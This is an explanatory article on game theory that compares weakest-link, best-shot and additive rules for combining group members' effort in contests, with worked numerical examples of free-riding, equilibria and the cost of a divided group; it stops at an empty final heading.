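# Weakest-link, best-shot and additive aggregation of group effort in contests

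## What are the weakest-link, best-shot and additive rules?

An aggregation rule is a function that turns the separate efforts of a group's members into the strength of the whole group. The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, which is the additive rule. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules in a paper in *Public Choice*. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the highest one does. Contest theorists, who study how rivals spend effort to win a prize, later adopted all three rules to describe groups that compete with one another.

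Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule with a story about Anarchia, an island at risk of flooding. Each inhabitant decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so that dyke's height determines how well the whole island is protected. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on behavioural economics, retells the story with four landowners. If Carl builds a low dyke, Andy's land floods even if Andy has built a high one. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* collects further examples from the literature, such as a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship and an orchestra in which one bad player spoils the performance.

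The best-shot rule fits defences that need only one success. If several countries each send a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, one success protects everyone, and the failed attempts add nothing. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, has used Hirshleifer's categories in an article on asteroid defence, with the reduction of greenhouse gases as the example of a good that depends on the sum of efforts. The best-shot rule can also apply to competition between firms. In *Top guns may not fire*, Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) give the example of research joint ventures, where one member's high-quality innovation benefits the whole venture and makes the other members' lesser innovations obsolete.

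In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to show how the same object can follow any of the three rules. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, the rule is additive. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest point, the rule is weakest-link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best-shot. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

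Brooks argues that even Anarchia is not really a weakest-link case. If two people, A and B, split a square island down the middle, each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square. If B builds a low dyke or none at all, A can run one more length of dyke across the middle of the island and enclose their own half. A then has to build three lengths instead of two, but A's land stays dry whatever B does. The islanders still have a reason to cooperate, though partly a different one from Hirshleifer's, because a dyke around the whole coast takes four lengths while separate protection takes five (three for A and two for B, who can use A's inner dyke). The objection leaves the mathematics of the weakest-link rule intact but narrows the cases to which it applies, since the lowest effort binds everyone only where no member can protect their own land alone.

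### The formulas, and whose effort counts

Write x_i for the effort of member i and X for the strength of the group. The rules are then:

- weakest-link: X = min x_i
- best-shot: X = max x_i
- additive: X = sum of x_i

Suppose a group has three members, who make efforts of 1, 4 and 7. The table shows the group's strength under each rule, before and after one member adds one unit of effort while the other two don't change theirs.

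| Rule | Strength | The member at 1 adds a unit | The member at 4 adds a unit | The member at 7 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-shot | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Additive | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The members spend 12 units in every row, but all 12 count only under the additive rule. Economists who study contests therefore need to distinguish a group's spending from its effective strength, the figure the aggregation rule produces. Under the weakest-link rule, nine of the twelve units add nothing to effective strength, and three members spending 1 unit each would be just as strong. Under the best-shot rule, five units add nothing.

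The table covers one small increase in effort, but larger increases matter too. Under the weakest-link rule, the member at 1 can raise the group's strength unit for unit up to 4, after which the member at 4 must also increase effort. Under the best-shot rule, the member at 4 can add up to three units without raising the group's strength at all.

Some rules fall between these extremes. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank its own weight. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analysed other rules more general than the plain sum.

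Which rule fits a group is a question of fact, and the answer can change what a policymaker should do. Sandler (2006) makes this point about burden-sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism and limiting the spread of weapons. The rule is not always obvious. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a statistical test of whether allies' defence efforts combine by the best-shot or the weakest-link rule, and applied it to four alliances, including the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente before the First World War.

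### A contest between two groups

Hirshleifer's islanders are a single group contending with the sea. A model of competing groups also needs a second group and a formula for who wins. The version here follows Chowdhury and colleagues but has two groups instead of any number.

All members of both groups choose their efforts simultaneously and independently. An aggregation rule turns each group's efforts into a strength, X for the first group and Y for the second. The groups can follow different rules. For example, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) study weakest-link defenders against best-shot attackers. A contest success function converts the two strengths into chances of winning. In a ratio contest, the first group's chance is its share of total strength, X/(X+Y), or one half if no one makes any effort. The weaker group therefore still has some chance of winning, unlike in an all-pay auction,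 where the stronger group wins for certain and no one gets their effort back.

The prize is a shared prize: every member of the winning group enjoys it, including those who did nothing. Each member pays for their own effort, win or lose. If winning is worth v to a member who makes effort x, that member's expected payoff is

v · X/(X+Y) − x.

Suppose winning is worth 40 to each member of the earlier group, with efforts of 1, 4 and 7, and the rival group has a strength of 12. Under the additive rule, the group wins half the time, so each member's expected benefit is 20, and their payoffs after the cost of effort are 19, 16 and 13. Under the best-shot rule, the chance of winning is 7/19, or 37 per cent, and the payoffs are about 13.7, 10.7 and 7.7. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance falls to 1/13, or about 8 per cent. The member with an effort of 1 still gains 2.1, while the other two lose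 0.9 and 3.9. Under all three rules, the member who does least has the highest payoff, because every member gets the same benefit from winning but bears the cost of their own effort.

The amount v is the member's **stake**. Chowdhury and colleagues measure it in the same units as effort, so one can subtract cost from benefit directly. If some effort would raise the group's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it is worth 4 units to a member with a stake of 40 and 0.8 units to a member with a stake of 8. If the effort costs 2 units, only the first member would make it. Stakes may differ because members care differently about the outcome, or because the group divides the prize unevenly. Differences in stakes can also represent differences in cost. In Varian's model, effort costs c per unit and a member's choice depends on the ratio v/c, so a member whose effort costs twice as much behaves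 like one with half the stake.

How much strength would a member want to pay for? One more small unit of strength raises the expected prize by v·Y/(X+Y)² per unit. A member whose own effort moves the group's strength one for one will go on adding effort as long as that figure exceeds 1, the cost of the unit. Setting the two equal gives the strength at which the member stops:

X = √(vY) − Y.

With a stake of 40 and a rival at 10, this comes to √400 − 10, which is 10.

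The additive rule leads to **free-riding** because one member's effort can replace another's. Suppose the group has two members with stakes of 40, the rival's strength is 10, and one member already supplies 10. The other member would have supplied 10 if acting alone, and so now adds nothing. Both expect 20 from the prize, but the contributor keeps only 10 after subtracting the effort supplied, while the free-rider keeps all 20. In theory, free-riding should be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this ordering in the laboratory.

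A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no single player gains by deviating alone. Brooks reproduces a small weakest-link game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer that shows how there can be more than one. Two players each decide whether to pay 1. If both pay, each receives 2; otherwise neither receives anything. When both pay, each is up by 1, and a player who stops paying falls to 0. When neither pays, both have 0, and a player who starts paying alone falls to −1. Both situations are Nash equilibria, although everybody prefers the first. (There is a third, in which each player pays with probability one half and expects nothing on average.)

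When effort can take any value, there is a range of equilibria instead of just two. Each islander wants to match the other's dyke up to some height, and will not build above that height however high the other goes. Hirshleifer's original paper drew one diagram wrongly, as if the islanders' preferences were those of an intermediate rule, and he corrected it in 1985. The corrected diagram shows that any common height is an equilibrium, from zero up to the lower of the two islanders' maximums. Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the top of the range, and Varian also calls that the natural outcome, since both players are better off there than at any other equilibrium. This prediction relies on the players' good sense, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not rule out the lower ones. *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that people in experiments usually do worse than this.

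A **coalition-proof equilibrium** is a Nash equilibrium in which no set of members within one group can do better by changing their efforts together. Suppose that three members with stakes of 40 follow the weakest-link rule against a single opponent whose stake is also 40. If each member makes an effort of 2.5 and the opponent makes 7.5, nobody gains by changing their effort alone. A member who does more leaves the group's minimum unchanged, one who does less loses more in expected prize than they save in effort, and the opponent is already making their best reply. Each member's payoff is 7.5. If all three raised their efforts to 10 together, each would get about 12.9 against the same opponent, so the equilibrium is not coalition-proof. When all three members and the opponent make efforts of 10, no such agreement helps. The coalition-proof test can therefore single out one prediction where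 the Nash test leaves many, and Chowdhury and colleagues cite a proof by Lee (2012) that weakest-link contests have only one coalition-proof equilibrium. The test assumes that members can talk to each other and trust what they hear.

### What a rival changes

When people produce a public good for its own sake, the link between effort and benefit is fixed. If islanders build a better dyke, for example, the sea does not rise in response. A group member who knows what the others will do can therefore work out their best effort from their own stake and cost. Varian's basic model of reliability has this form, since the probability that a system works depends only on the efforts of the people who maintain it.

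In a contest, a member's best effort also depends on the other side's effort, first rising with it and then falling. For a member with a stake of 40 whose effort counts in full, the formula above gives a best effort of 7.5 against a rival effort of 2.5, 10 against 10, 7.5 against 22.5, and zero against 40. A stronger opponent makes extra effort more worthwhile until the contest is so nearly lost that saving the effort is better.

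The opponent reasons in the same way, so a group's internal problems change how much effort the group faces, whereas the sea in the dyke example does not respond to what the builders do. In the three-member example, the opponent exerts an effort of 7.5 against a group stuck at 2.5, compared with 10 against a group at 10. Against the weaker group, the opponent exerts a quarter less effort and wins three times in four instead of half the time.

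How strongly the rival reacts depends on the contest success function. Varian adds an attacker to the reliability model by letting the outcome depend on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If the defender's cost is smaller relative to their stake than the attacker's, the attacker makes no effort and the defender does just enough to deter them. If it is larger, the defender works at the limit of their capacity and the attacker does enough to keep them there. A ratio contest has no such abrupt switch. Between two individual players with stakes of 40 and 10 and equal costs, the equilibrium efforts are 6.4 and 1.6, and the weaker player still wins one time in five. Results from one setting may therefore not carry over to another, because the same gap in stakes can make the weaker player give up under one formula but keep competing under the other.

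A rival also changes what counts as too little effort. Higher dykes all round make Anarchia safer, so free-riding leaves the community with less protection than its members would jointly choose. In a ratio contest, the two sides' efforts partly cancel, so if both raise their effort from 1 to 10, the odds stay even. More effort by one group may well be good for that group, but for the two groups together it only uses up part of the prize's value, unless it matters to the rest of the world which of them wins.

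## Who contributes and who free-rides under each rule?

Under all three rules, a member whose effort counts in full adds effort until the value of one more unit of strength, v·Y/(X+Y)², equals its cost of 1. This is called the first-order condition. The rules lead to different results because they differ in whose effort counts.

One example can illustrate all three rules. Two identical groups compete in a ratio contest. Each has three members, with stakes of 6, 4 and 2, referred to below as "the 6", "the 4" and "the 2". Both groups follow the same rule, everyone knows everyone's stake, and each unit of effort costs 1.

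### The additive rule

Suppose that both groups have a strength of 1.5. An extra unit of effort is then worth 6 × 1.5/3² = 1 to the member who values the prize at 6, 0.67 to the member who values it at 4, and 0.33 to the member who values it at 2. Since a unit costs each member 1, the first member does best by supplying 1.5 and the other two by supplying nothing. Each group wins half the time, so the three members expect 3, 2 and 1 from the prize. After subtracting the cost of effort, the first member is left with 1.5, which is less than the 2 that the second member gets without contributing.

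No other division of the work is an equilibrium. The term Y/(X+Y)² is the same for every member of a group, so two members with different stakes can't both satisfy the first-order condition. If another unit of effort were worth exactly its cost of 1 to the member with a stake of 4, it would be worth 1.5 to the member with a stake of 6, who would add more. That would lower the value of further effort to the member with the smaller stake, who would cut back, and this would continue until that member supplied nothing.

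Kyung Hwan Baik proved the general result, in papers from 1993 and 2008, that only members with the highest stake in their group contribute. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) gives the resulting efforts. If the highest stakes in the two groups are v and w, the first group's strength is v²w/(v+w)² and the second's is vw²/(v+w)². Two individuals with stakes of v and w would make the same efforts if they competed alone. The first group wins with probability v/(v+w). If the groups are identical, each group's strength is a quarter of the highest stake. The formula in *Optimal Group Contest* (Lee and Song, 2014) gives the same result for two groups with constant unit costs.

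The group invests too little because the member who values winning at 6 ignores what it is worth to the others. Winning is worth 12 to the three members combined, so at a strength of 1.5 a small increase in strength would be worth twice its cost to the group. If the rival stayed at 1.5, the group would do best with a strength of about 2.74. Its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 65 per cent, and its members' combined payoff from 4.5 to 5.0. This gain depends on the rival not responding. If both groups overcame free-riding, each would settle at a strength of 3, the odds would still be even, and each group's combined payoff would fall to 3.

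### Does a larger group have an advantage?

The formulas for the additive rule depend on the highest stakes but not on the number of members. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, studied the effect of group size in one of the earliest models of contests between groups. In economics, rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain a favour, often from a government. In an example from Sheremeta, two towns lobby for a county's road budget.

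Suppose one town has 3 residents, the other has 300, and every resident has a stake of 6. The first-order condition is the same for every resident and fixes only the town's total. Each town supplies 1.5 in total and wins half the time. If residents split this equally, each supplies 0.5 in the small town and 0.005 in the large one. Any other division of the 1.5 is also an equilibrium, including one in which a single resident supplies all of it. Cai and Sarangi, in *Multi-battle Group Contests*, find the same indeterminacy when several members tie for the highest stake, even if one group has a head start.

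Sheremeta interprets the result to mean that free-riding in the larger group grows just enough to cancel its advantage in numbers. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* describes the larger group's chance of winning as equal to or greater than the smaller group's. The two descriptions are compatible because the chances are equal in the basic case, where stakes are equal and costs are constant. Each resident of the large town is still better off, because more people share the same total cost.

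### When do members with lower stakes contribute?

The prediction that a single member does all the work depends on each unit of effort costing the same. In the model, the hundredth hour of work costs the member with a stake of 6 no more than the first, so the group never has a reason to turn to anyone else. If each further unit costs more than the last, and the first costs almost nothing, everyone contributes something. Sheremeta, crediting Esteban and Ray (2001), notes that it is then no longer an equilibrium for the members with lower stakes to contribute nothing.

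For example, let an effort of x cost x² instead of x. The marginal cost is then 2x, so the first-order condition becomes v·Y/(X+Y)² = 2x. In the equilibrium between the two groups, the members with stakes of 6, 4 and 2 supply about 0.61, 0.41 and 0.20, in proportion to their stakes. Every member now contributes, but some free-riding remains because each still ignores the others' benefit.

A limit on what the member who values the prize at 6 can spend has a similar effect. If costs are constant again but this member has only 0.8 to spend in each group, they spend all of it and the member who values the prize at 4 adds 0.2. At the resulting group strength of 1, another unit of effort is worth exactly its cost of 1 to the second member, but only 0.5 to the member who values the prize at 2, who still contributes nothing. It is therefore most plausible that one member does everything when the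 keenest member has enough to spend and their cost per unit doesn't rise with effort.

Some members may even prefer their group to lose. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, consider regions that compete to host an airport. Some residents of the chosen region would gain jobs, while others would suffer noise and traffic. Each resident can work for the region's bid, sabotage it, or do both. The region's strength is its total work minus its total sabotage, with sabotage weighted by its effectiveness. In equilibrium, nobody does both, and opponents free-ride on one another just as supporters do. Depending on the stakes and the effectiveness of sabotage, either the resident with the most to gain in each region works alone for the bid, or the resident with the most to lose in each region sabotages it alone.

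### The weakest-link rule

Lee and Song illustrate the weakest-link rule with the team pursuit, a speed skating and cycling event in which the slowest member's performance counts for the whole team. Any member whose effort is above the group's minimum can cut back to it without lowering the group's chance of winning, so in equilibrium all members of a group make the same effort.

No member gains by exceeding the common effort alone, but a member who does less lowers the group's strength by the same amount. A member with a stake of v is willing to stay at the common level as long as v·Y/(X+Y)² is at least 1, where X is the group's own strength and Y is the rival group's. The member with the lowest stake is the first to fall below 1, and so limits how high the common effort can be. For the member with a stake of 2, when both groups are at the same level m, the expression is 2m/(2m)², or 1/(2m),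 which is at least 1 only if m is 0.5 or less.

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort level from 0 to 0.5 is an equilibrium if every member of both groups chooses it. When the rival group's strength is 0.5, the member who values the prize at 6 would like their own group's strength to be 1.23, and the member who values it at 4 would like it to be 0.91. Neither can raise the group's strength alone, because it equals the lowest effort in the group.

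Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, showed that for any number of groups, the members with the lowest stakes are decisive and there are many Nash equilibria, only one of which is coalition-proof. In the example, everybody supplies 0.5 in the coalition-proof equilibrium. If both groups were at 0.2, the three members of either group could all gain by raising their effort together. At 0.5, any further increase would make the member who values the prize at 2 worse off, and the others can't strengthen the group without that member. Lee and Song describe this power to hold the group back as a kind of veto.

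Lee concludes that weakest-link contests have no free-riding problem in equilibrium. No member leaves the work to others, but the group can still fall short of the strength that would be best for its members jointly. At an effort of 0.5, the members with stakes of 6, 4 and 2 have payoffs of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If the rival group stays at 0.5, the members' combined payoff would be highest at a common effort of about 0.91. The member with a stake of 2 would be worse off at that effort than at 0.5, which is why Lee finds that members with high stakes have a reason to subsidise those with low ones.

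### Identical groups, unequal results

The weakest-link contest also has equilibria in which the groups supply different efforts. Suppose every member of one group supplies 0.1 and every member of the other supplies 0.3. For a member who values winning at 2, the last unit of effort is worth 3.75 in the weaker group and 1.25 in the stronger one, so neither wants to supply less. Supplying more alone would achieve nothing, because a group's effort is that of its lowest contributor. The weaker group wins a quarter of the time and the stronger group three quarters. Their members have the same stakes and differ only in what they expect from one another.

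Everyone in the weaker group would gain if all three members raised their efforts together. If each raised their effort to 0.47 and the rival stayed at 0.3, the group's chance of winning would rise from 25 to 61 per cent. The payoff would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 for the member who values the prize at 6, from 0.9 to 2.0 for the member who values it at 4, and from 0.40 to 0.75 for the member who values it at 2. But a member who raises their effort to 0.47 when even one other member does not loses about 0.37 without improving the group's chance of winning.

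The member whose low stake limits the group also needs the most assurance that the others will follow before joining an increase in effort. The member with a stake of 6 would gain 1.8 from a successful joint increase, and so should take the risk if the chance that both others will follow is above 17 per cent. The member with a stake of 2 would gain only 0.35, so the chance has to be above 52 per cent. If this member regards the other two as equally reliable and their decisions as independent, that means being about 72 per cent sure of each.

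Bosco, Gilli and Sorrentino (2024), in *A Max-Min Two-Group Contest with Binary Actions and Incomplete Information*, show the same tension in a simpler game. Two groups of two compete in an all-pay auction, and each member either works, at a cost of 1, or rests. A group has a strength of 1 if both members work and 0 otherwise, and a tie gives each group an even chance. If the prize is worth more than 2 to each member, a group does best when both members work, whatever the rival does, but both resting is also an equilibrium. With a prize between 2 and 4, resting is risk-dominant, meaning that a member who thinks the partner is equally likely to work or rest does better by resting. Working is risk-dominant only when the prize is above 4. The existence of a better equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a group will reach it, especially when the prize is only modestly larger than the cost.

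In the 6-4-2 example, a group benefits from a higher common effort only if its rival's effort stays the same. When everyone in both groups supplies 0.1 instead of 0.5, the odds are still even and each of the six members saves 0.4. They would save even more if everyone supplied zero, which is also a Nash equilibrium because no member can raise their group's minimum alone. But it isn't coalition-proof, because a group would be certain to win if all its members made a tiny effort.

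### The best-shot rule

In four-ball golf, each side has two players and counts only the better score. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) use it as an example of the best-shot rule. If two members of a group both make an effort, the one who does less could stop without affecting the result, and if they tie, either could. In equilibrium, therefore, at most one member of each group is active, and that member competes against the rival group's active member as in a contest between individuals.

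This gives one equilibrium that looks just like the additive case, in which the member with a stake of 6 in each group supplies 1.5 and the others contribute nothing. The members with stakes of 4 and 2 wouldn't want a group strength above 1.5 if they had to provide all of it themselves, so they have no reason to contribute. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the highest-stake members supply the effort.

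But under the best-shot rule, the active member can also be the one with the lower stake. Suppose that in each group the member with a stake of 4 is active and the member with a stake of 6 rests. The active members each supply 1, and each group wins half the time, so each resting member expects 3 from the prize. Under the additive rule, the high-stake member would add to the low-stake member's effort. Under the best-shot rule, the high-stake member would have to supply the entire new effort, because the low-stake member's contribution would stop counting. The high-stake member's best effort against a rival at 1 is about 1.45, which would raise the group's chance of winning from 50 to 59 per cent. That increase is worth 0.55 to the high-stake member but costs 1.45. This would leave the high-stake member with 2.10 instead of 3, so the high-stake member prefers to rest.

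Chowdhury and colleagues call equilibria of this kind perverse, since the member with most to gain from winning does nothing. The first-order condition can't rule them out because it only covers small changes in effort, and a small effort by that member would have no effect. One has to compare the member's payoff from doing nothing with the payoff from taking over completely.

That comparison shows why the 2 can't be the group's only contributor. If only the 2 contributes on each side, each 2 supplies 0.5. The 6 again gets 3 by contributing nothing, but could take over with an effort of 1.23. That would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 71 per cent, which is worth 1.27 to the 6. The 6 would take over, because its payoff would rise from 3 to 3.04. The 4 wouldn't, since taking over would reduce its payoff from 2 to 1.67.

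An equilibrium can also be perverse in only one group. Suppose the active player values the prize at 6 in the first group and at 4 in the second. They supply 1.44 and 0.96, so the first group wins 60 per cent of the time. The second group's other player, who values the prize at 6, gets 2.4 by free-riding and would get only 1.56 by taking over. Either player can be active in each group, so the example has four equilibria.

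### How unequal can the stakes be?

For identical groups, one can work out the largest gap in stakes that allows the keenest member to rest. Let the active member in each group have a stake of v, so that both groups have a strength of v/4. A resting member with a higher stake of w gets w/2. By taking over, that member would choose the ideal strength √(wY) − Y and would keep (√w − √Y)². With Y equal to v/4, resting is at least as good if

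w/2 ≥ (√w − √(v/4))².

Rearranging gives w/v ≤ (1 + √½)², or about 2.91. The ratio 6/4 = 1.5 is well below this limit, and 6/2 = 3 is just above it.

The square in this formula is essential, because without it the limit would be only about 1.71. Proposition 2 in Chowdhury and colleagues seems to omit the square, but their table of equilibria for two active groups includes it, and the reasoning in their proof implies it, because it compares the square roots of the stakes. The stakes of 6, 4 and 2 are consistent with both versions, because 1.5 is below both limits and 3 is above both. Sheremeta gives an example with stakes of 60 and 30 in each group, and lists an equilibrium in which a member with 30 is active on each side and the members with 60 rest. The ratio of 2 lies between the two limits, so only the version with the square allows this equilibrium. A direct comparison of payoffs supports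 that version, since a member with 60 gets 30 by resting and about 25 by taking over.

When the groups differ, the limit becomes (1 + √p)², where p is the group's chance of winning with its current active member. If the group is likely to win anyway, a member whose stake is up to nearly four times the active member's can stay idle, because stepping in would gain them little. In a group that is likely to lose, even a modest difference in stakes is enough to bring the keenest member in. For the member with a stake of 2 to contribute while the member with a stake of 6 stays idle, their group would need at least a 54 per cent chance of winning. The rival group's active member would need a stake of about 1.7 or less, and that group has no such member.

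Perverse equilibria bear on what the economist Mancur Olson (1965) called the exploitation of the great by the small, in which minor members of a group, such as an alliance, leave the burden to the largest one. If the member with a stake of 6 always did the work, that member would gain nothing from joining the group, because someone with the same stake who competed alone against the rival's member with a stake of 6 would also supply 1.5 and keep 1.5. In the equilibrium where both members with stakes of 4 are active, the member with a stake of 6 keeps 3. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this possibility can justify coalitions under the best-shot rule, and mention military alliances and research joint ventures. The argument shows that a strong member might benefit but gives no reason to expect that it will, since the equilibrium in which the strong member works is always available too. Chowdhury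 and colleagues add that a strong member may also gain from an alliance because allies who might have been opponents no longer compete against it.

The organiser of a contest may care which equilibrium occurs, because total effort is 3 when the member with a stake of 6 is active in both groups, 2.4 when this happens in only one, and 2 when it happens in neither. If the two groups are identical and the stakes are shares of a prize that the organiser can divide, the organiser could rule out the perverse equilibria by giving one member of each group more than 2.91 times as much as any other member.

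### Free-riding and failure to coordinate

The table compares five equilibria of the example. In each row, both groups behave in the same way and each wins half the time.

| Equilibrium | Efforts of the 6, 4 and 2 | Strength of each group | Payoffs of the 6, 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 1 |
| Best-shot, the 6 active | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 1 |
| Best-shot, the 4 active | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
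| Weakest-link, highest | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Weakest-link, a lower one | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9, 1.9, 0.9 |

In the highest weakest-link equilibrium, the group's members spend 1.5 in total, as much as the member with a stake of 6 spends alone under the additive rule, but their group is one third as strong. The totals match only because the highest stake in this example is three times the lowest.

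A group's highest stake is decisive under the additive rule and its lowest is decisive under the weakest-link rule, so the favourite under one rule can be the underdog under the other. For a laboratory experiment, Sheremeta designed one group with a manager whose stake was 90 and two workers whose stakes were 15 each. The other group had the same total stake, with 60 for the manager and 30 for each worker. In theory, the first group should win 60 per cent of additive contests, with its manager supplying an effort of 21.6 and the other manager 14.4. In the coalition-proof equilibrium under the weakest-link rule, each member of the first group supplies 3.3 and each member of the second supplies 6.7, so the first group wins only one time in three. A bonus for the manager would therefore help a group only under the additive rule.

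The failures also differ in whether an agreement among the members could fix them. Suppose that in the additive contest, with the rival at 1.5, the member who values the prize at 6 promises to supply 2, the one who values it at 4 promises 0.5, and the one who values it at 2 promises 0.25. If all three keep their promises, they are all better off than before, with payoffs of about 1.88, 2.09 and 1.04. But if the others kept their promises, the second member could get 2.4 by supplying nothing, and the third could get 1.25 in the same way. The first would also gain by cutting back. The surer members are that the others will contribute, the more attractive it is to hold back.

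Under the best-shot rule, promises of extra effort from several members are useless, because only the highest effort counts. The members could agree on who should be active, and nobody would then want to break the agreement. But they would disagree about whom to choose, because the member with the 6 and the member with the 4 each prefer that the other do the work. The others would have to pay the member with the 6 to exert more than 1.5, because additional effort costs that member more than it brings in.

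A weakest-link group stuck at an effort of 0.1 against a rival at 0.3 can reach 0.47 without any such payment or enforcement. Once everyone contributes 0.47, the member who values the prize at 2 cannot gain by contributing more or less, and the members who value it at 4 and 6 would lose by contributing less. An agreement to raise effort together is therefore self-enforcing, as long as each member believes the other two will keep it.

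## How much does division cost a group that faces a single opponent?

A group is divided when each member decides alone how much effort to make, even if all of them want to win. It is under one command when a single decision-maker sets everyone's effort to maximise the members' combined payoff. Comparing the same group in both conditions, against the same opponent, shows how much it loses by being divided. The numbers in this comparison are calculated from the ratio contest with a constant cost of 1 per unit of effort, and are not published findings.

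The opponent is a single player with a stake of V, who chooses an effort of Y. In a divided group, one member's stake determines how strong the group becomes. Call that stake v. Applying the first-order condition to that member and to the opponent gives vY = VX, so the two strengths are in the same proportion as the two stakes, and the group wins with probability

v/(v+V).

As before, v is the highest stake under the additive rule and in the standard best-shot equilibrium, and the lowest stake in the coalition-proof weakest-link equilibrium. Chowdhury and Topolyan derive the efforts for this last case in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*. Their weakest-link group faces a best-shot group, whose one active member is equivalent to the single opponent here.

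### Four members with equal stakes

Suppose the opponent has a stake of 4 and the group has four members, each with a stake of 1. Together, the members value winning as much as the opponent does. The highest and lowest stakes are both 1, so the divided group wins 1/(1+4), or 20 per cent, of the time under every rule. Its strength is 0.16 and the opponent's is 0.64.

Under the additive rule, a commander counts the benefit to all four members, while each unit of strength still costs 1, so the group behaves like one player with a stake of 4. Both sides reach a strength of 1, and the group wins half the time. The best-shot rule gives the same result, but the commander orders one member to supply the whole unit. That member expects 0.5 from the prize and bears a cost of 1, so the order has to be binding or the others have to share the cost.

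Under the weakest-link rule, the chance of winning stays at 20 per cent. Raising the group's strength by one unit takes one unit of effort from each of the four members. Compared with a single member, the commander counts four times the benefit and four times the effort, so the commander chooses the same effort of 0.16 per member that the members would have chosen.

The gap between 20 and 50 per cent depends on the opponent's stake. If V is 0.25, for example, the divided group wins 80 per cent of additive contests and the united group wins 94 per cent. But whatever the opponent's stake, putting four equal members under one command quadruples the group's odds of winning under the additive and best-shot rules and leaves them unchanged under the weakest-link rule.

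### Three keen members and a laggard

Now let the stakes be 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 0.1. They still add up to 4, but one member hardly cares who wins. The table compares this group with the previous one.

| Rule | Equal stakes, divided | Equal stakes, one command | With a laggard, divided | With a laggard, one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20% | 50% | 24.5% | 50% |
| Best-shot | 20% | 50% | 24.5% | 50% |
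| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 20% |

Under the additive and best-shot rules, the divided group does slightly better than before, because its highest stake has risen from 1 to 1.3 and the laggard does no harm. In the best-shot case, the limit that Chowdhury and colleagues place on the gap in stakes rules out an equilibrium in which only the laggard is active. With the group's chance of winning at 2.4 per cent, a member could stay idle only if their stake were at most about 1.3 times the active member's, and here it is 13 times as high.

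Under the weakest-link rule, the laggard's stake of 0.1 gives the group a 0.1/4.1 chance of winning, or about 2.4 per cent. A commander who can override the laggard restores it to 20 per cent, because the commander acts on the group's average stake, which is still 1. A single command therefore makes the group's chance depend on the average stake instead of the lowest under the weakest-link rule, and on the total instead of the highest under the other two. If all the stakes are equal, the lowest is the average, so a single command gains nothing under the weakest-link rule.

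The fall to 2.4 per cent comes from the gap between the four members' stakes. Free-riding can't explain it, since all four make the same effort.

Poor coordination can also hurt a weakest-link group, even with equal stakes. The 20 per cent figure assumes that the four members reach the best of their equilibria. If each expects the others to supply only 0.04, each supplies 0.04 as well. The opponent's best reply is then 0.36, and the group wins 10 per cent of the time. A single commander removes this problem by setting all four efforts, so no member has to guess the others' efforts.

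### Uniting part of the group

Some members may be able to act together even if the whole group can't. Under the additive rule with equal stakes, a pair that decides jointly behaves like a member with a stake of 2 and raises the group's chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent. A trio raises it to 43 per cent. Members outside the pair or trio contribute nothing. If the group splits into two pairs, its chance is still 33 per cent, because the pairs free-ride on each other.

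*Between-Group Contests over Group-Specific Public Goods with Within-Group Fragmentation* (Dasgupta and Neogi, 2017) analyses this kind of division under the additive rule. Two communities of equal size compete over how to divide a public good, such as a legal code that can be more secular or more religious. Each community consists of factions that coordinate perfectly within themselves but not with one another. Only the largest factions make an effort, and the more fragmented community gets the smaller share. If one community has four times as many factions as the other and the harm from losing is proportional to the share lost, the more fragmented community gets 20 per cent of the good. If both are equally fragmented, each gets half. These shares match the winning chances in the example with equal stakes.

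The penalty for division is smaller when each further loss does more harm than the last. If the harm rises with the square of the share lost, the community with four times as many factions gets 33 per cent rather than 20, because its larger loss gives it more to gain from recovering part of it. This effect is absent when the stake is fixed, so the 20 per cent figure may exaggerate the penalty in conflicts that end in compromise.

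Dasgupta and Neogi leave the weakest-link rule to future research, but in the model with fixed stakes, the effect of an alliance under that rule depends on who joins it. If the three members with stakes of 1.3 unite without the laggard, the group's chance of winning remains 2.4 per cent. If just one of them forms a joint command with the laggard, the pair's average stake is 0.7, and the group's chance rises to 0.7/4.7, or about 15 per cent. Adding another of the three to the joint command raises it to 18 per cent.

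### Does winning more often make the members better off?

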